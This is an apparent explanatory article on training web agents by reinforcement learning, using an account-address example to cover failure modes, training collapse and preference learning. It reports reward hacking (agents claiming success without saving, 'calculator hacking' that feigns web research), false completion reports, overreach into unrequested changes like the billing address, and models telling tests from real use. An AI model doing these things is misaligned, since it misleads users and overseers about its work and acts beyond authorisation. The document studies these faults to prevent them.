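# Strange and Unintended Actions in Web Agents Trained by Reinforcement Learning, and the Use of Preference Learning to Suppress Them

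## Web agents, their training, and the kinds of bad action

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. It reads pages and acts on them by clicking, typing, navigating or answering, and developers build such agents for jobs like comparing products, filling in forms and changing account settings. Many developers now train them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a program or a second model judges the attempt, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. This raises success rates but can also leave the agent with unwanted habits, such as clicking a dead button repeatedly, stopping before the work is finished, passing the judge's check without doing the task, or changing things that the user never mentioned. Preference learning, which trains a model on pairs of actions with one marked as better, can be used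 to suppress these habits, although most researchers who have applied it to web agents have tried to raise success rates rather than improve conduct.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses a request to update the mailing address on the user's account as an example of a typical job. Suppose the account is with an online shop. On the account page, an "Edit" link beside the mailing address opens a form with a "Save" button. The account also has a separate billing address, which the user has not mentioned.

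### How a web agent works

A web agent works in a loop, which begins when the browser supplies a description of the current page, either as a screenshot or as text. The text comes from the DOM, the tree of elements from which the browser draws the page, or from the accessibility tree, a simpler version that screen readers use. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models with screenshots and with text on seven self-hosted websites. The models' pass rates were 21 to 51 percentage points lower with screenshots alone, though the two setups also used different agent software.

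The model then writes a response, usually some reasoning followed by an action in a fixed format. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent thirteen tools. Twelve let it click, hover, drag, type text, press keys, scroll, load a URL, go back, wait, and open, switch or close tabs. The thirteenth, "done", ends the attempt and delivers the final answer. Software around the browser executes the action and returns the new page with a short message on what changed, and the loop starts again. The loop stops when the model calls "done", the agent runs out of steps, or the browser fails. To change the address, the agent opens the account page, clicks "Edit", types the new address over the old one, clicks "Save", looks at the page that comes back and reports to the user.

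A step is one action together with the page state in which the agent took it. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including every page and every action. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. It is written π(aₜ | Hₜ), the probability of action aₜ given the history Hₜ of what the agent has seen and done so far. The history matters because a single page shows only part of the situation. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, therefore treats the problem as one of partial observation, in which the agent sees a page but not the underlying state that matters. For example, the mailing address is stored in the shop's database, and the page can give a misleading view of what is stored there.

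Long histories take a lot of compute to process, especially when they contain images. Yang and colleagues keep only the latest screenshot, but all of the agent's earlier reasoning and the messages from the browser. A version trained without the earlier reasoning had a success rate 23.7 points lower on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. They conjecture that the reasoning works as a memory of plans and attempts, and that an agent without it has to plan from scratch at every step.

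### Three kinds of training and their signals

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the agent on recordings of good behaviour by raising the probability of each recorded response given the pages that came before it. Yang and colleagues used only 412 recordings, which were successful attempts by a much larger model on 70 websites. The training signal is dense because every step has a response to copy, but it covers only the situations in the recordings. One wrong click can take the agent to a page that no recording contains, where it is more likely to err again. Hu and colleagues cite the standard bound on this effect. If the agent errs with probability ε at each step of a task of H steps, the total loss in performance can grow as H²ε in the worst case, so doubling the length of the task may quadruple that loss.

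Preference learning trains the agent on preference pairs, each containing two actions for the same situation, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. On the completed address form, the chosen action might be a click on "Save" and the rejected one a click on a box that copies the new address to the billing record. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the chosen action's probability relative to the rejected one's. It measures both changes against a reference policy, which is a frozen earlier version of the model, typically the one produced by imitation learning. The agent does not need to use a browser during this training.

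In reinforcement learning, a program or model called a verifier examines the finished trajectory and assigns a reward, commonly 1 for success and 0 for anything else. For the address task, the verifier might query the shop's database, or a language model might inspect the last screenshots and the agent's closing message. The reward does not identify which steps helped or hurt.

A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. The algorithm divides these differences by the spread of the rewards and applies each result to every action in that attempt. A pointless click in an attempt that successfully saves an address therefore becomes more likely, along with the click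 on "Save", while a sensible first step in a failed attempt becomes less likely. These errors should partly cancel over many attempts, but this is not guaranteed.

In Verma's scheme, a deployed agent learns form (valid tool calls and orderly turns) from imitation, judgment and safety from preference learning, and task success from reinforcement learning. Verma puts preference learning second on the grounds that reinforcement learning would otherwise weaken a guardrail to gain a few points of task completion. This practitioner's argument is plausible, but other developers skip the preference stage. Yang and colleagues went straight from imitation to reinforcement learning, and average success on three live-web benchmarks rose from 39.3% for the original model to 52.0% after imitation and 68.4% after reinforcement learning. Those benchmarks measure only success, so the results don't show how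 a preference stage would have affected safety.

### From small simulated pages to realistic sites

Early automation replayed recorded clicks and broke when a button moved. According to Hu and colleagues, between about 2015 and 2022 researchers trained agents by trial and error on small synthetic web pages, notably in World of Bits (2017) and MiniWoB++ (2018). The agents' neural networks were also small, and often learned the layout of the practice pages instead of the skill. Models that understand both images and language changed this from 2023 onwards. Training moved to simulated shops, then to self-hosted sites such as those in WebArena (which include a working shop, a forum and a software-development site), and then to the live web.

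*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such training has become, with 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 websites. It also has 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website that never appears in training. The verifier, a language model, checks each attempt against a written list of criteria and gives reward only if the attempt meets all of them. Reinforcement learning on the training tasks raised the test success rate of an open model with 8 billion parameters from 26.2% to 42.9%.

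*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a second team with the same lead author, removes much of the idle time by keeping the browsers running while the model updates. It collects about 3,100 trajectories an hour, compared with 1,050 to 1,300 with WebGym's own software. With a changed training objective as well, the agent succeeded on 45.4% of the same test tasks but only 7.1% of the hardest group, and each figure comes from a single training run. Early in this training, successful attempts took about five steps on average and failed ones more than twelve. At those lengths, the agent takes more than 15,000 actions an hour, far more than anyone could read, so the verifier's score is the only check on most of them.

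The live web also limits what an agent can safely practise, because exploration means trying actions that nobody anticipated. Verma insists that agents able to change or delete things must train on a copy of the site, never the real one. *WebHarbor* (2026) replaces live websites with deterministic mirrors, which are copies that respond the same way each time. It keeps OpenWebRL's starting model, training method and reward definition, so any difference in results should come from the mirrors.

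### Five kinds of bad action

An action can be malformed, meaning the browser software cannot read it, or impossible, meaning the page does not offer it. For example, an agent that correctly decides to open the address form may write the command in the wrong format, or may try to click "Change address" on a page whose link reads "Edit". *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports a case in which the agent's reasoning recommended scrolling, but the software executed nothing because the output missed the required format. Impossible actions can be very common in small models. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which was given a list of the possible actions on each live page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. Most often, the model tried to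 use elements that suited its plan but were not on the page, such as "Search" or "Explore". Larger models also attempt impossible actions, but this figure does not show how often.

Malformed actions are easy to detect because software can check their format. Yang and colleagues withhold reward from any attempt that breaks the format and give a negative reward to one that ends because of repeated format errors.

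Degenerate actions execute without trouble but do not advance the task. For example, the agent might click "Save" six times on a button that does not respond, scroll up and down the account page, return an empty turn, or call "done" with the form filled in but unsaved. In the *AI Planning Framework* tests, about 21% of the standard WebArena agent's actions were repeats, and the software halted any attempt that repeated an action more than three times on an unchanged page. Stronger models have such habits too. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed 102 failed attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found mostly scrolling loops, unfinished exploration, premature answers, invalid actions and half-completed forms. They had trained nothing on these sites, so local reinforcement learning cannot explain all of these habits. Repeating an action is not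 always a fault. If the shop's server is slow, a second click on "Save" after a pause may be right. Whether an action is degenerate depends on what the agent could have learned from the page since its last attempt.

Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task. Suppose the verifier checks only the agent's closing message. An agent that skips the form and writes "Your address is now up to date" earns the same reward as one that saves the new address, and takes fewer steps. This looks like a premature stop, but here training rewards it and will make it more frequent. Yang and colleagues saw the general pattern when they replaced their verifier with a weaker one, an untuned 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose during training, but the success rate on the test tasks was much lower than with the stronger verifier.

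An agent can falsely report success without reward hacking. Yin and colleagues altered websites in several ways, such as showing a "Saved" message when the server had stored nothing. Across all the alterations, 75% of the failures of six text-reading agents came from the agent declaring the run finished while a required change was still missing. The agents earned no reward in the test, and many failed to check the result. But a verifier that relied on the same message would reward the false report, and over thousands of attempts the mistake could become a learned policy. The researchers avoided this problem by scoring runs from the website's stored data.

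Some actions go wrong because what the agent has learned does not fit an unfamiliar page. The shop redesigns its form so that "Save" leads to a second page, where the user must confirm a standardised version of the address. The agent, used to forms that end at "Save", stops one page early or clicks where the old button was. The alterations by Yin and colleagues left the instruction and the criterion for success unchanged, and a competent user could recover from each one. Even so, agents' pass rates fell by 22.9 points on average, compared with 10.0 points for people on their first attempt. This drop is an imperfect measure of the effect of unfamiliarity, since the alterations include server errors and phishing emails as well as changes of layout. It also measures only task success in a browser, for agents that the researchers did not train.

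Overreach differs from the other faults in that the action works. The agent saves the new mailing address, then also changes the billing address or deletes the old address from the user's address book. The user did not authorise these extra changes, though they may seem helpful. A verifier that checks only for the new mailing address will pass the attempt. Yin and colleagues catch some overreach by listing, for each task, the data that must stay unchanged. If the task is to mark five invoice emails as read, an agent that marks those five and an unrelated sixth fails. Their test checks stored data, so it would miss an agent that opened a private document it had no reason to read. The error list in *Fara-1.5* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, includes the opposite fault, stopping at a critical point even though the user has explicitly given permission to continue.

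### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers call both pages and actions "out of distribution." A page is out of distribution when it differs from those in the training data, as every website in WebGym's test set does by design. An action is out of distribution when it is very improbable in the current state under the training data or the reference policy. Hu and colleagues use a stricter definition and count only actions to which the policy that produced the data gives zero probability. Language models seldom give a readable sequence of words a probability of exactly zero, so researchers studying web agents have to choose how improbable an action must be to count.

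A web agent can meet either condition without the other. On the redesigned address form, which is unfamiliar, the reference policy may put nearly all its probability on calling "done" straight after "Save", because that is how forms ended in its training data, and this action is wrong. On the old, familiar form, the agent might instead click "Close account", which is both improbable and wrong.

An improbable action can be correct, however. Suppose the familiar form shows "Saved" but the server has stored nothing. The agent should reload the account page and check the address. Few recordings of ordinary users contain that step, since most people see "Saved" and leave, so a policy trained on them will give it a low probability. Reinforcement learning depends on such actions because it can improve on the recordings only by finding actions they rarely or never show. In the OpenWebRL tests, the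 final agent succeeded in 64% to 74% of single attempts, depending on the benchmark, but in over 90% of tasks when it had four attempts. Some of that gap may come from the websites changing between attempts. The rest suggests that workable courses of action are often among the policy's less likely choices. A blanket penalty on improbable actions would suppress these along with the bad ones.

An overreaching action can have a high probability. If most people in the recordings ticked the box that copies a new mailing address to the billing record, a model that imitates them well will tick it too. A KL penalty, which penalises departures from the reference policy's probabilities, would then encourage the agent to keep taking this unauthorised action. Only this user's request can authorise changing the billing address, regardless of how often other users did so.

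## How training collapses into repeated, empty or premature actions

Repeated clicks, empty turns and early stops can become more frequent during reinforcement learning even when the verifier judges every attempt correctly. One cause is that a single reward applies to every step in an attempt, good or bad. Another is that the agent learns from attempts it produced itself, so once its behaviour narrows, the next batch of training data narrows too. Verifiers that reward the wrong thing cause different problems, which can add to these.

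Researchers have observed these failures in browsers, games and maths problems that a model solves by running code. In every case they measured task success, not safety, and their explanations do not fully agree.

### One reward for every step

The value that GRPO applies to every action in an attempt is called the group-relative advantage. For an attempt with reward r, it is

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

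If two of eight attempts at changing the mailing address succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

Suppose one of the failed attempts opens the account page, clicks "Edit", types the new address correctly and then calls "done" without saving. Only the last action was wrong, but all four receive −0.58, just as a pointless scroll in a successful attempt receives +1.73. GRPO in this form does not work out which steps within an attempt deserve the reward or the blame, a task called credit assignment.

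Comparing attempts corrects some of the error. If the agent clicks "Edit" in all eight attempts and two succeed, the click receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which cancels out. The correction fails for good actions that are rare. If the agent reloads the account page to check the stored address in only one attempt, and that attempt fails for some other reason, the check receives −0.58 with nothing to offset it, so the agent becomes less likely to check next time. The penalty for a failed attempt also grows as the agent improves. When seven of eight attempts succeed, the failed one has an advantage of −2.65, which applies to every step in it, including the sound ones.

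When every attempt in a group fails, the group gives no learning signal, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If all eight attempts click a dead button until they run out of steps, training does nothing to discourage the clicking. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that finds the right item and picks the right colour but never clicks "Buy Now", so it scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing useful. A group in which every attempt succeeds also gives no learning signal, so training does not remove pointless steps that all the attempts share.

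Weak agents produce many groups in which every attempt fails. If an agent succeeds in 6% of its attempts, about 60% of its groups of eight will contain no success, compared with about 17% for an agent that succeeds in 20%. Both figures assume equally hard tasks, and the true shares will be higher if some are much harder. This is one reason developers usually begin with imitation.

### Imitation as a cause and as a cure

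Web agents were stopping prematurely before they were built on language models. Liu, Guu and colleagues introduced the MiniWoB++ pages, which an agent operates through a real browser, in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018). They trained a neural network on ten human demonstrations of each task and then by reinforcement learning. One task was to tick between 5 and 12 checkboxes and press "Submit". The network tended to press "Submit" before ticking them all, and its success rate was 0%, compared with 98% on a version with at most six boxes. It also sometimes got stuck ticking and unticking the same box.

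Liu and colleagues suggest that this happened because every demonstration contains a click on "Submit", while the boxes to tick vary, so the network learned the click best. They attribute the ticking and unticking to the same cause, overfitting to parts of the demonstrations.

They therefore stopped training the network directly on the demonstrations and instead extracted rough outlines from them, such as "click a textbox, then enter some text". A separate, simpler policy tried out actions that fitted an outline, and the network learned from the attempts that earned a reward, as well as from its own attempts. The same network then succeeded on 84% of the long checkbox tasks. But the method did not work on all long tasks. On a 12-step task that involved acting on every matching post in a social media feed, it succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 1% for the original method.

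For modern language models, the evidence on imitation supports the opposite conclusion. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the self-hosted websites of WebArena-Lite. It used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 from rule-based checks, and compared three starting points.

| Starting point | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
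|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 6.1% | Slightly lower |
| Imitation of 9,460 recorded attempts | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Imitation with long written reasoning added | 24.5% | 30.3% |

Without imitation, the model tended to write incomplete or malformed actions, such as ones missing a required argument. Wei and colleagues think it therefore earned too few rewards to learn from, which fits the arithmetic of groups in which every attempt fails. They also suggest that the long written reasoning taught the model fixed patterns and limited its exploration. The evidence for this claim is weaker, because the gap between 33.9% and 30.3% is only six of the 165 test tasks.

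The averages also don't show losses on individual sites. Reinforcement learning after ordinary imitation raised success on the software-development site from 16.7% to 53.3% but lowered it on the forum from 42.1% to 26.3%.

The two studies are compatible because their setups differed. Liu and colleagues taught a small network from ten demonstrations, while Wei and colleagues started with a pretrained language model and used thousands. An agent needs enough imitation to earn some rewards, but a narrow set of demonstrations can teach it only the action they all share. For web agents that action is usually "done", because successful demonstrations end with it regardless of what came before.

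### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a collapse they call the Echo Trap, in which the model's reasoning and choices become nearly identical from one attempt to the next. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on three games and on WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent searches and clicks using text commands. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options with random payoffs. In Sokoban, it has to push boxes onto targets, and in Frozen Lake, it has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole.

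In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. In the same experiments, performance on WebShop, the task most like web browsing, improved without collapsing, probably because the model's knowledge of language gave it high rewards from the start. The evidence for the Echo Trap therefore comes from games.

The options in Bandit have names such as "Teacher" and "Engineer". Early in training, the model reasoned in varied ways about what each name suggested about risk and payoff. Later, it repeated the same phrases and made the same choice. Over 200 training steps, its reasoning shrank from an average of 66 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 18. In Sokoban, it shrank from 307 to about 90.

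Wang and colleagues think that training amplified shortcuts already present in the model. When a stock phrase happens to precede a rewarded choice, the phrase becomes more likely along with the choice. The attempts grow more alike, and the model tries fewer alternatives that might have earned more. The reward doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the outcome. The researchers found attempts that earned high rewards despite incoherent reasoning.

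To prevent the collapse, they trained only on the tasks where rewards varied most between attempts. They tested this with GRPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate the reward still to come at each point in an attempt. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. GRPO benefited only modestly.

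### Empty turns and improbable words

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a collapse in which the model's output becomes more random instead of more uniform. The model solves maths problems by writing Python code, reading the result and continuing for several turns. Training went smoothly with only one turn. With more turns, performance collapsed and training showed repeated spikes in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of data pushes on the model's parameters.

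They traced the difference to the output of the Python interpreter. This text can be very unlike the model's training data, which makes the model's predictions less certain and makes it more likely to pick a token to which it gave a very low probability. That token becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the input becomes even less like the training data. In one attempt that they plotted, the model's token probabilities were high in the first turn and dipped in places in the second and third. By the fourth, they had fallen so far that the response was nonsense.

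A frequent symptom is a "void turn", a response that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. It may contain half-written code or repeated text, or it may end too soon. The nearest equivalent for a browser agent is a turn with no valid action.

Improbable tokens disturb training out of proportion to their number. Xue and colleagues derive a formula for the gradient that one token produces at the model's output layer. Leaving out a factor for the length of the attempt, its size is

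ρ × |A| × √(1 − 2P(c) + Σⱼ P(j)²)

A is the attempt's advantage, P(c) is the current probability of the chosen token c, and the sum runs over every token the model could have chosen. The ratio ρ is P(c) divided by the probability of c when the model generated the attempt.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The square root is about 0.014 if the model chose the likely token and 1.40 if it chose the unlikely one, so the unlikely choice has about a hundred times as much effect on the model.

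The ratio ρ can add much more. Developers often update the model several times on one batch, so probabilities shift between updates. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a ratio of 1.02, but a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 10. GRPO and PPO use a rule called clipping, which limits the effect of a high ratio in successful attempts but not in failed ones.

Credit assignment makes this worse. Improbable tokens are more common in late turns, but when they cause a failure, training penalizes the good early turns equally. Xue and colleagues argue that this pushes the model towards answering in a single turn. A web agent under the same pressure might learn to call "done" after the first page or two.

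Their remedy is to exclude any attempt that contains a void turn from the update. On AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, the resulting model scored 50.5, compared with 20.8 for ordinary multi-turn training. Excluding only the least probable tokens gave 23.3, and excluding only those with the highest ratios gave 26.3. When the researchers ended each attempt at its first void turn but still trained on it, the score was 26.1. These are the best scores within 1,000 updates, because the alternatives were unstable.

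This filter stops void turns from distorting the update but does not penalise them. Training continues to reinforce successful attempts, which rarely contain void turns. Xue and colleagues caution that void turns may not be a useful signal in other kinds of task. A web agent can fail by taking a long series of valid actions, such as scrolling, and the filter would keep all of these.

### Uneven turns with equal credit

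In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) investigated why GRPO training crashes on WebShop and Sokoban. On WebShop, training crashed for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes long reasoning before it acts, but not for the same model with reasoning turned off or for Qwen2.5-3B. On Sokoban, it crashed for both reported models, which had 3 and 7 billion parameters.

They first tested whether the cause was entropy collapse, in which the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens and its output loses variety, as in the Echo Trap. Removing the division by the standard deviation, which might have made the advantages swing too widely, did not help. They also plotted the spread of rewards during training and concluded that entropy collapse was probably not the main cause. Removing the KL penalty did not prevent the crash, and using more tasks with fewer attempts at each only delayed it.

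This evidence against entropy collapse is indirect because it measures how much the results vary rather than the wording, which is what entropy measures. Attempts with nearly identical wording can still end differently if one click differs, so a wide spread of rewards does not rule out a loss of variety in the wording.

Li and colleagues blame two features of GRPO instead. It gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, although turns differ in difficulty and in how much they affect the result. Its advantages are also noisy because they are based on a few attempts in an environment the agent does not fully control. They argue that together these features overtrain the model on easy turns until it collapses.

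A critic can give each turn its own advantage. In the simplest version, this is the change in the predicted final reward over that turn. Suppose an agent has to change an address, and the critic estimates its chance of success at 0.25 at the start, 0.40 once the form is open and 0.70 once the new address is typed in. If the agent then calls "done" without saving, the final reward is 0. Opening the form gets an advantage of +0.15, typing the address gets +0.30, and the premature "done" gets −0.70. GRPO would give all three actions the same negative advantage.

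Li and colleagues tested ordinary PPO, in which the critic makes an estimate at every token, and their own version, in which it makes one per turn. Neither crashed, so the critic probably accounts for most of the stability. The turn-level estimates probably account for a further gain in reward. On Sokoban, the turn-level version earned an average reward of 2.29 with the smaller model, against 1.93 for ordinary PPO, and 3.74 with the larger one, against 2.90. On WebShop with the long-reasoning model, the two were nearly equal at 0.55 and 0.54.

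A stable run can still score poorly. The same Qwen3 model scored 0.55 on WebShop with reasoning and a critic, but 0.78 under plain GRPO with reasoning turned off. Critics also need careful tuning. Li and colleagues had to set the critic's learning rate five to ten times higher than the policy's, and small changes to either rate could ruin training.

### Early mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Repetition can also result from an earlier mistake. Djuhera and colleagues give an example from Sokoban, where the agent can push boxes but not pull them. The agent pushes a box against a wall, which looks like progress, but it can then no longer reach the side it needs to push from. It circles aimlessly until the attempt ends. GRPO penalises the circling and the irreversible push equally, even though the box would still be stuck if the agent stopped circling.

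Websites have similar traps, such as a cancelled order or a form that the user can submit only once. If most of the agent's attempts at a task fall into the same trap early on, every attempt in many groups will fail, and the agent will learn nothing from those groups about avoiding the trap.

Djuhera and colleagues address this by searching during training. At each turn the agent proposes several actions, and the software tries them, scores the results and continues only the most promising partial attempts. In their main version, the software considers four actions at a time and keeps two partial attempts. On WebShop, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a success rate of 85.3%, compared with 70.3% for a baseline that used the filtering method of Wang and colleagues. The agent does not need to search after training.

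More data alone does not explain the gains. On Frozen Lake, doubling the number of ordinary attempts raised success only from 48.7% to 49.5%, while search with the same budget reached 60.7%. But widening the search from two partial attempts to 30 reduced success to 45.1%, because the selected attempts no longer resembled what the agent would do by itself.

These results show that search improves exploration, but they don't show that it stops collapse, because the gradient norm had no spikes under any method, including the baseline, in the Sokoban runs that the researchers plotted. Search also requires software that can try an action and then return to the previous state. A developer could build this into a copy of a website but could not depend on having it on the live web.

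### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts disagree most clearly about randomness. In the Echo Trap, the model's output becomes too uniform, while in Xue and colleagues' account it becomes too erratic. Wang and colleagues found signs of both. Their Bandit model repeated itself late in training, but sudden rises in entropy often accompanied collapse when they used GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban. These may be two different failures, or the erratic phase may follow the uniform one.

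Equal credit across turns cannot be the whole explanation either. Training also collapsed on Bandit, which has only one turn. In Li and colleagues' own WebShop tests, GRPO gave every turn equal credit both with and without long reasoning, but only the run with long reasoning crashed. Wei and colleagues also gave equal credit, and their agents improved steadily on realistic websites after imitation training. Equal credit seems to do the most damage when combined with another problem, such as very long outputs or unfamiliar input.

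Studies also differ on whether a critic prevents collapse. Wang and colleagues found that PPO, which uses a critic, delayed the collapse on Sokoban but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues, who built on the same software, report no crashes with PPO on that game. Wang and colleagues used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, and the training settings also differed, so we cannot tell from these two results whether a critic is enough to prevent collapse.

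For web agents, the results from MiniWoB++ and WebArena-Lite deserve the most weight because they come from real browsers. They suggest that narrow imitation training can make an agent stop too early, and that a language model with too little imitation training may receive too few rewards to learn. The WebShop results come second because WebShop reduces a shop to text commands. The Echo Trap and void turns are plausible risks for web agents, but the direct evidence for them comes from games and maths. In most of these accounts, training penalises whole attempts. One response is to compare individual steps, as some developers do when they build preference pairs.

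### Signs to watch for during training

The repetition rate is the share of actions that repeat an earlier action on an unchanged page. Measuring it separately for successful and failed attempts helps explain why it is rising. A rise among successful attempts suggests that training is rewarding the repeats along with the useful steps, and a penalty for repetition may help. A rise only among failed attempts may mean that the agent is getting stuck because of a mistake earlier in the attempt.

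Entropy normally declines during training as the agent settles on what works. Wang and colleagues associate a steady decline with healthy learning, and rapid rises or erratic changes with collapse. The Echo Trap also lowers entropy, so a smooth decline does not prove that learning is healthy. They therefore also track the spread of rewards between attempts at the same task. With PPO on Frozen Lake, this spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban, both fell near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. The spread also shrinks when an agent succeeds at nearly everything, so a developer has to read it alongside the success rate.

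Spikes in the gradient norm tend to come late. In Wang and colleagues' PPO runs, they appeared at step 170 on Bandit, 110 on Sokoban and 90 on Frozen Lake, and recovery was unlikely after that. A developer who sees such a spike is probably better off returning to an earlier saved version of the model than continuing to train.

Length is harder to interpret, because it can fall when an agent is getting worse or when it is improving. Reasoning got shorter during the Echo Trap, but Djuhera and colleagues' best WebShop agent took fewer turns than their baseline (5.8 against 6.8) and succeeded more often. In the WebArena-Lite runs, the number of interactions rose at first and then fell while the reward levelled off. Wei and colleagues interpret the fall as growing efficiency, but an agent that had started giving up early on hard tasks could produce the same curve.

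The share of early stops can distinguish between these two possibilities. An early stop is an attempt in which the agent calls "done" while a required change is still missing from the website's stored data. The length of failed attempts is a second check. They often run long, as they did early in the AsyncWebRL training, so if they become much shorter while the success rate stays flat, the agent is probably giving up sooner.

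## How faulty rewards teach the wrong actions

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, even when the reward was undeserved. A verifier may pass a failed attempt, or a formula may reward something that merely accompanies good work, such as using a search tool. The agent can then learn a habit that raises its score without helping the user. This can happen while the reward climbs smoothly and without training collapsing.

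Only part of the evidence comes from web agents in browsers. The rest comes from ChatGPT conversations and a small search agent that queries a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Most of the evidence is about task success or honest reporting, and very little is about unauthorised actions.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI deployed in ChatGPT in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calls this "calculator hacking" and describes it as a new form of reward hacking. For example, if a user asks what a two-year phone contract costs in total, the model might enter 24 × 30 in the browser tool and present the result as if it had looked up the current price.

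OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, lists the behaviour as a form of deception called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Judging by the name, using the calculator let the model avoid the citations that a real search would have required.

Williams and colleagues do not identify the reward that taught the model to do this, but a simple mistake in the reward would be enough. If the reward counts any call to the browser tool as research, the model earns as much for using the tool to do a sum as for searching, and the sum takes less work. A verifier that checks only the final answer would not detect this, because the answer may still be correct. A web agent could learn something similar from a reward for checking its work. If the reward counts any page load after "Save" as a check, the agent can load the shop's home page and falsely report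 that it has confirmed the new address.

The habit was rare but persistent. In March 2026, a grading model that read both GPT-5.4's reasoning and its answers found the habit in 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, or about one in 2,800. It found a related fault, claiming to have completed a task without doing so, in 259.1 of every 100,000 responses. Williams and colleagues do not trace that fault to a reward, but a web agent makes the same kind of error when it reports that it changed an address without saving the change.

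### Simulating a deployment before release

To find such habits before release, Williams and colleagues take real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misconduct, and a grading model counts the known kinds. The researchers use the counts as forecasts and compare them with real traffic after release.

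Ordinary conversations can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, and they also look less like tests. When asked whether its own attempts came from a test or from real use, GPT-5.2 classified about 99% to 100% of attempts at traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

Williams and colleagues retrospectively simulated the GPT-5.1 deployment, and the audit found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have used this method to find it before release. The researchers treat this as limited evidence because it involves one fairly common behaviour.

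Their forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The forecast also implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when the rate actually tripled. The researchers had finalized the forecast after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes.

An earlier version of the exercise, done before the release, was also reassuring. OpenAI used it to estimate rates of misconduct and concluded that very significant increases were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories.

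To find the cause of the error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own real conversations. The original and regenerated responses answered the same user requests, so any difference in the rate of misconduct had to come mainly from the simulation software. This difference explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main fault was that their system for generating responses differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the real system.

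That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts for some other tool-related faults were accurate. For misstating or inventing tool results, the simulation predicted 198.2 cases per 100,000 and the observed rate was 206.8. Across all 20 kinds of misconduct, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

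An underestimate of this size could also lead researchers to miss a new fault. The researchers calculated that an audit of 700,000 real conversations should reliably detect a new behaviour that occurs at least 2.9 times per 100,000. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, its simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would have been below that threshold.

Simulation is harder for agents that act, because the new model cannot safely practise on live systems and its mistakes may develop over hundreds of actions. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model that tried to tell real attempts from simulated ones was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing.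 When the imitating model lacked those aids, the error rate was 11.6%. Simulating web agents would require similar copies of websites and their stored data, but the study did not test this.

### How model judges and fixed rules go wrong

A website offers more concrete evidence of success, such as a changed form or a confirmed database transaction, than a conversation does. Hu and colleagues point out that rewards based on such evidence are easier to audit than people's preferences, but can still be incomplete or open to gaming. The developer therefore has to test the verifier too.

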